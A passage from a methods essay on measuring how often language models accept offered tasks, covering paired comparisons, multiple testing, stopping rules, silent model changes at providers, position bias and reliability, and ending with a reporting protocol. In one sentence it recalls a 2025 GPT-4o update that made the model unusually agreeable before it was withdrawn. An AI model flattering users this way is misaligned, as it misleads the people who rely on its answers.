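These numbers apply to a single prompt version. They are also safe to use for a complete set of versions with equal numbers of replies. If the wordings are a sample of the possible wordings, the researcher should use the same ones for both offers and calculate the difference within each wording. A wording that makes the model more willing to accept tends to raise both acceptance rates, so its effect on the difference mostly cancels out.

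With 12 wordings, 40 replies to each and the variances from the earlier example, the difference between two offers has a standard error of 12.5 points if each offer has its own wordings. If the offers share wordings and their choice probabilities have a correlation of 0.8 across those wordings, the standard error falls to 6.1 points. Miller recommends the same pairing for comparing models on test questions. He writes in a worked example that a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by a third, but by his formula it reduces the variance by half.

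A bootstrap has to keep paired observations together when it resamples. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares four versions of a model on 200 prompts with eight replies each, and resamples whole prompts with all their replies. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library for paired and clustered data like this.

### Testing many differences

Twelve prompt versions form 66 pairs, and a researcher who compares every pair will probably find some differences that aren't real. With 20 independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5 percent level is 64 percent.

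The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 20 tests, each result has to be significant at 0.25 percent. Detecting a difference between 50 and 60 percent would then take 732 replies for each offer instead of 385. Larsen used this correction when comparing temperatures. Larsen also made many comparisons in a separate search for prompt features that predict instability, and describes the results as hypotheses to test.

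A single test of whether all versions share the same rate avoids the 66 comparisons, but it also needs enough data. Foster ran such a test with only ten replies per version, and it missed an order effect in Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Choosing a version after seeing the results causes the same problem, even without a formal test. If a model accepts exactly 50 percent of the time under all 12 versions, and each gets 40 replies, the highest measured rate will average about 63 percent. In a 2025 study cited by Messing, Baumann and colleagues examined research that uses language models to label data. They found that a dishonest researcher could have reversed the direction of 68 percent of the statistically significant effects by choosing the model and prompt.

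### Deciding when to stop

A researcher who keeps adding replies until the result is significant is also more likely to find an effect that isn't there. Suppose a model's true rate of choosing an option is 50 percent, and the researcher tests whether it differs from 50 percent after every 50 replies, up to 500. Stopping at the first significant result raises the risk of a false positive from 5 percent to about 19 percent.

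The usual way to avoid extra false positives from repeated testing is to fix the number of replies in advance. If replies are expensive, the researcher can instead plan a few interim tests with a stricter significance threshold. With five equally spaced tests, a threshold of about 1.6 percent at each keeps the overall risk of a false positive near 5 percent.

Broadwater instead suggests collecting replies until the estimate is precise enough. This is less risky than stopping at a significant result, because the rule doesn't favour a particular conclusion. But it can still stop too soon if it uses the simple standard error. A model that accepts 80 percent of the time has an 11 percent chance of accepting ten times in a row, which would make the estimated standard error zero. The Wilson interval after those ten replies runs from 72 to 100 percent, so a rule that requires a margin of 10 points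 would continue sampling. Setting a minimum and maximum number of replies in advance is also sensible. When the wordings are a sample, the rule has to account for the variation between them and add new wordings. A margin based only on repeats would keep shrinking even if the average over all possible wordings remained uncertain.

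## When is an accept rate a stable property of a model?

A narrow confidence interval shows that repeating the experiment under the same conditions would give a similar rate, but not that the rate would be similar next month, with the options swapped, for a different letter, or when the model has real work to do. Each of these changes needs a separate test, and passing each test supports a different claim.

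| What the accept rate does | What a researcher can then claim |
|---|---|
| Repeats on another day | This service gave this rate for these prompts over this period |
| Holds when order, labels or wording change | The rate reflects the offer and not one way of presenting it |
| Carries over to related offers and contexts | The model has a general tendency, such as preferring translation to sorting |
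| Predicts what the model does when the choice has consequences | The model will probably act this way in use |

A rate can pass the first test and fail the second, as it would for a model that always picks the first option.

### The same name on another day

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in a way that made it unusually agreeable, then withdrew the update within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that the model kept its name throughout. An accept rate measured that week might describe a system that nobody can use any more.

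Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether OpenAI's metadata could identify the system behind a model name. Some of OpenAI's replies carry a fingerprint, a code for the configuration that produced them. Between March and May 2026, they collected 69,600 fingerprints from six model names, always with the same prompt and settings. No fingerprint accounted for more than 19 percent of the replies under any name. Even the most stable name, a GPT-4o version dated May 2024, had 37 fingerprints. But a new fingerprint may only reflect a change in hardware or software, so these results don't show that the models' behaviour changed.

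In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) instead monitored the models' outputs at 189 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider, for more than four months. Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens in the reply. They flagged a change when the average probabilities moved much further than usual from one day to the next.

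The method flagged 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a three-month study of one endpoint has about a one in five chance of including a change. The risk depends heavily on the provider, since Fireworks had 2.2 suspected changes per endpoint per year and OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none. The method flagged a change in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service, so a model with the same name can be stable at one provider and not at another.

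Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 changes. Anyone can download a fixed copy of such a model, but a company that hosts it can still alter the software, add hidden instructions or round the parameters to a lower numerical precision to save money. Chauvin and colleagues can't tell these causes apart, and they had no confirmed record of changes to check their results against. One provider, Nebius, told them it makes changes regularly.

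Neither study measured accept rates, and a detectable change in token probabilities may hardly affect them. If rounding the parameters added 0.2 to the log-odds of taking the translation, an accept rate of 50 percent would rise to 55 percent, but a rate of 95 percent would rise only to 96 percent. Hourly monitoring is still useful where a service reveals token probabilities, and would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. When it detects a change, the researcher should measure the accept rate again.

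A new version of a model needs its own measurement, even if the name barely changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 had opposite position effects on professional tasks in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Models with different names can also give the same results. In GYROval, Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT gave identical proportions of answers on all 214 scenarios where both produced usable replies.

### Repeats and contexts vary separately

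In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) separated the variation between repeats from the variation between contexts. They told 15 models to play each of 100 personas and, as each persona, to answer 30 questions from a survey of moral views with a rating from 0 to 5. They repeated each question ten times, for a total of 30,000 requests per model.

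The standard deviation of the ten ratings was calculated for each persona and question. The average of these standard deviations measures how much a model's answer varies when the prompt stays the same. The ten ratings were then averaged, and the variation in those averages between personas measures how much the assigned character changes the answer.

The variation between repeats differed greatly between models, averaging about 0.01 rating points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.30 for DeepSeek V3, Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast. The variation between personas ranged only from 0.66 to 1.04 points. Across the 15 models, the correlation between the measures of stability over repeats and sensitivity to personas was −0.03, so a model that gives almost the same answer on every repeat can still change it a great deal under another persona.

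The size of the difference between models partly reflects the temperature of 0.1, which suppresses most of the variation between repeats. Costa and colleagues found that the gaps in their stability score grew as the temperature fell. Changing an answer to suit a persona isn't an error, since the model was prompted to do so.

GYROval tests something closer to an ordinary choice. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible courses of action, and measured how often each model chose the more secular or more emancipative one. The models did so in 80 percent of their answers when judging someone else's behaviour, but in 57 percent when acting as an agent. Across four roles, DeepSeek V3.2's score on the emancipative scale varied by 7 percentage points, while GigaChat 2 Max's varied by 46.

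Each role came with different scenarios, which could explain part of this. With 28 scenarios per role on each scale, a model that always answers a given scenario the same way would typically show a range of about 18 points even if the role had no effect. GigaChat's range of 46 points is well beyond that, but many of the smaller ranges are not. Translating the same scenarios into Russian moved the scores of 11 models by an average of only 3 to 4 points, and changing the temperature had no significant effect on any of them.

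In Trhlik and colleagues' study, changing the deployment context likewise changed many choices but left the broad ranking of outcomes intact. A model's general preference for one kind of task over another can therefore stay the same across contexts even when its accept rate changes.

### From an answer to an action

There is less evidence on whether a rate predicts what a model does when the choice has consequences. Didenko and colleagues cite work by Kovač and colleagues in which models' expressed values correlated with their behaviour in a donation task at below 0.3. They also cite a 2025 study by Shen and colleagues in which models' measured values correlated with their ratings of corresponding actions at roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Both results concern broad values, so an offer that describes one specific task may well predict behaviour better.

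Wang and colleagues note that people's stated preferences differ systematically from what they choose, and that the same may be true of models. Making a model start the task it picks brings the measurement closer to real use, but to test whether the accept rate predicts behavior, a researcher would have to measure the rate first, then compare it with the model's choices in a situation where they determine which work gets done.

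### How one order creates a difference between models

Comparisons between models can fail even when every rate is precise and stays the same when measured on another day. In the following invented example, both models prefer the translation by 0.4 in log-odds, but Model P has a position effect of 1.2 towards the first option and Model Q has one of 1.2 towards the second.

| | Translation first | Translation second | Average |
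|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 83% | 31% | 57% |
| Model Q | 31% | 83% | 57% |

A researcher who always listed the translation first would report a 52-point difference between models with the same preference. With 400 replies from each, the margin of error would be about 6 points, so the false difference would look like overwhelming evidence. Listing the translation second would give equally strong evidence for the opposite conclusion.

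Didenko and colleagues explain that each model has its own bias towards a slot in the list, so keeping the option of interest in the same slot adds a constant offset to that model's score. The offset is constant in log-odds, not in percentage points, and more scenarios or repeats won't remove it.

Didenko and colleagues' own main experiment has this weakness. They kept the option order fixed after a pilot found no substantial order effects, but they no longer have a record of how many scenarios or which models the pilot included. The more secular or emancipative answer came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where an automatic word-based check could identify it, so a model that favours second options would score as more secular and more emancipative. They acknowledge this and plan to rerun some of the models in both orders.

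The offset also complicates their main finding, that the ranking of the models is more stable across roles, themes, languages and temperatures than chance would explain. If a model's position bias is similar in all of these conditions, it raises or lowers that model's score in all of them, which would make the ranking look more stable.

### Reliability as a share of variance

Psychologists use generalizability theory to work out how much of the variation in a set of scores comes from the people they want to compare, and how much from the questions, the raters or chance. For language models that all answer the same V prompt versions with R replies to each, the reliability of their average rates is

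reliability = σ²_model / (σ²_model + σ²_model×version/V + σ²_reply/(V·R))

Here σ²_model is the variance between the models' true average rates. The second term, σ²_model×version, is the variance from versions raising some models' rates and lowering others'. The last, σ²_reply, is the average variance of single replies within a version. A reliability of 1 means all the variation in the measured rates comes from differences between models, and 0 means none of it does.

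A version that raises every model's rate equally changes the rates but not the models' ranking. This relative coefficient therefore excludes such shared shifts. An absolute coefficient includes them by adding σ²_version/V to the denominator, where σ²_version is their variance.

Suppose the variance is 0.02 between models, 0.03 for version effects specific to each model, 0.01 for version effects shared across models and 0.18 within versions. The table compares four ways to allocate 120 replies per model.

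| Versions | Replies to each | Relative reliability | Absolute reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 30 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| 12 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 40 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

With one version, even unlimited replies would only raise the relative coefficient to 0.40. The coefficient also depends on which models are in the study. If the models were more alike, with a variance between them of 0.002, the relative coefficient for the design with 12 versions would be only 0.33, although each model's rate would be just as precise. A reliability coefficient therefore describes a comparison between models and can't show that one model's accept rate is stable.

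*The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) gives a real example of this dependence in a study of how many brands language models name in their recommendations. With five replies to each prompt, reliability was 0.96 across 250 distinct questions but 0.27 (interval 0 to 0.52) across five versions of one question. The 250 questions produced very different answers, so five replies to each were enough to tell the questions apart.

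Żatuchin now recommends using a pilot to set the number of replies. The number is four times the reply variance divided by the variance between the things being compared, which gives a reliability of 0.8. An earlier version of the paper recommended fixed numbers, but some of its results came from synthetic data, and Żatuchin has withdrawn those recommendations. The method is part of a commercial product from a company Żatuchin belongs to.

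Other recent applications treat language models as part of the measuring instrument. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) compares people's writing, with raters and tasks as sources of error. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) calculates relative and absolute reliability for ratings averaged over several models and prompts. The coefficients in these papers don't measure how well a test separates one model from another.

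A high coefficient can also come from a shared flaw in the prompts. In the example with 12 versions, suppose that 0.02 of the 0.03 in model-specific variance comes from option order. If all 12 versions used the same order, that 0.02 would count as variance between models, and the relative reliability would rise from 0.83 to 0.94. Half of the apparent variance between models would then come from position bias.

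Something similar seems to happen with psychological questionnaires. Didenko and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Meyer, Garcia and Wulff that gave 29 questionnaires to 56 models. People who agree with statements describing a trait tend to disagree with statements describing its opposite, but models that agreed more with one kind also agreed more with the other. A standard measure of internal consistency reached 0.85 to 0.96 on questionnaires where all the statements were of one kind, and fell towards zero on those that balanced the two kinds. Response bias accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the variance in the models' answers, compared with 9 to 16 percent in people's.

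### When one context is the right one

Most of this effort is arguably unnecessary for a company that uses a model in one product, with one prompt and a fixed menu. The company wants to know what the model does in that product. If the model accepts 90 percent of the time with that prompt and 50 percent on average over 20 others, the 90 percent is the useful figure. That figure should include any position effect, because the product's users will experience it.

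The objection is right about what to measure. Messing treats an agent's system prompt, tools and control loop as one more prompt variant, whose effect a researcher can average over. Averaging makes sense for a general claim about a model, but a company with only one such setup has no reason to include others in the average.

Even a rate for one context has a sampling error and has to be reproducible on another day. The context may also vary more than it first appears. If users write the offers themselves, the rate has to be measured on a sample of those offers. The company can use the rate to choose between two models for its product, but the comparison doesn't show which model has the stronger preference, and a change to the menu could reverse the result.

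### A protocol for one offer

The following plan takes an invented offer, translating a letter instead of sorting eighty words, from a pilot to a report.

1. **Define the claim.** The researcher wants the rate at which one model takes the translation in a forced choice, with immediate answers at temperature 1, averaged over ordinary ways of wording the offer. These settings stay fixed.
2. **Run a pilot.** Six wordings, each in all four combinations of order and label, with five replies to each prompt, make 120 replies. The researcher reads them to find refusals and misunderstandings. The rates differ between wordings with a standard deviation of about 12 points after allowing for sampling noise, and the variance within prompts is about 0.2.
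3. **Choose the size.** With 20 new wordings in the same four combinations and five replies to each, the standard error would be √(0.12²/20 + 0.2/400), or 3.5 points, for a margin of about 7. Six wordings give only a rough estimate of the variation, so the final margin may be wider.
4. **Fix the analysis.** Before collecting more data, the researcher writes down the number of replies, the weights, the rule for reading a choice and the treatment of refusals.
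5. **Collect the replies.** Each prompt starts a new conversation, and the prompts go out in shuffled order. The model takes the translation 62 percent of the time, 75 percent when it comes first and 49 percent when it comes second.
6. **Repeat on another day.** Two weeks later, the same 400 requests give 59 percent. Because the wordings are the same, the margin for the difference is about 6 points. There is no sign of a change, but the rate could still have fallen by as much as 9 points.
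7. **Try related offers and contexts.** The rate stays between 55 and 68 percent for five other pairs of letters and word lists, but drops to 33 percent when the offer arrives in the middle of a programming job.
8. **Let the choice have consequences.** The model receives both tasks in a working environment and has to finish the one it picks. It completes the translation in 57 of 100 runs, which is compatible with the original rate, though the margin for the difference is about 11 points.

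The researcher can report that the model leans towards the translation on average when the offer is made on its own, and that this tendency held over two weeks and in a small test with real work. The results don't show that the model prefers the translation regardless of its position in the list, or that it would choose the translation during a programming job.

If a second model judges the replies, a pilot should also test the choice of that model. In Messing's safety data, differences between three judge models accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance, far more than the wording of the prompt did.

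At a minimum, a paper should disclose:

- the full text of every prompt, including any system prompt
- the exact model name and version, the provider, the dates and, for open-weight models, the numerical precision
- the temperature, top-p and reasoning settings, and whether the service is known to apply them
- the numbers of acceptances, rejections, refusals and unreadable replies, and how the researcher classified them
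- the rate for each order and label, as well as the average and its weights
- the number of wordings and replies, and which sources of variation the margin of error includes
- which decisions the researcher made before seeing the results
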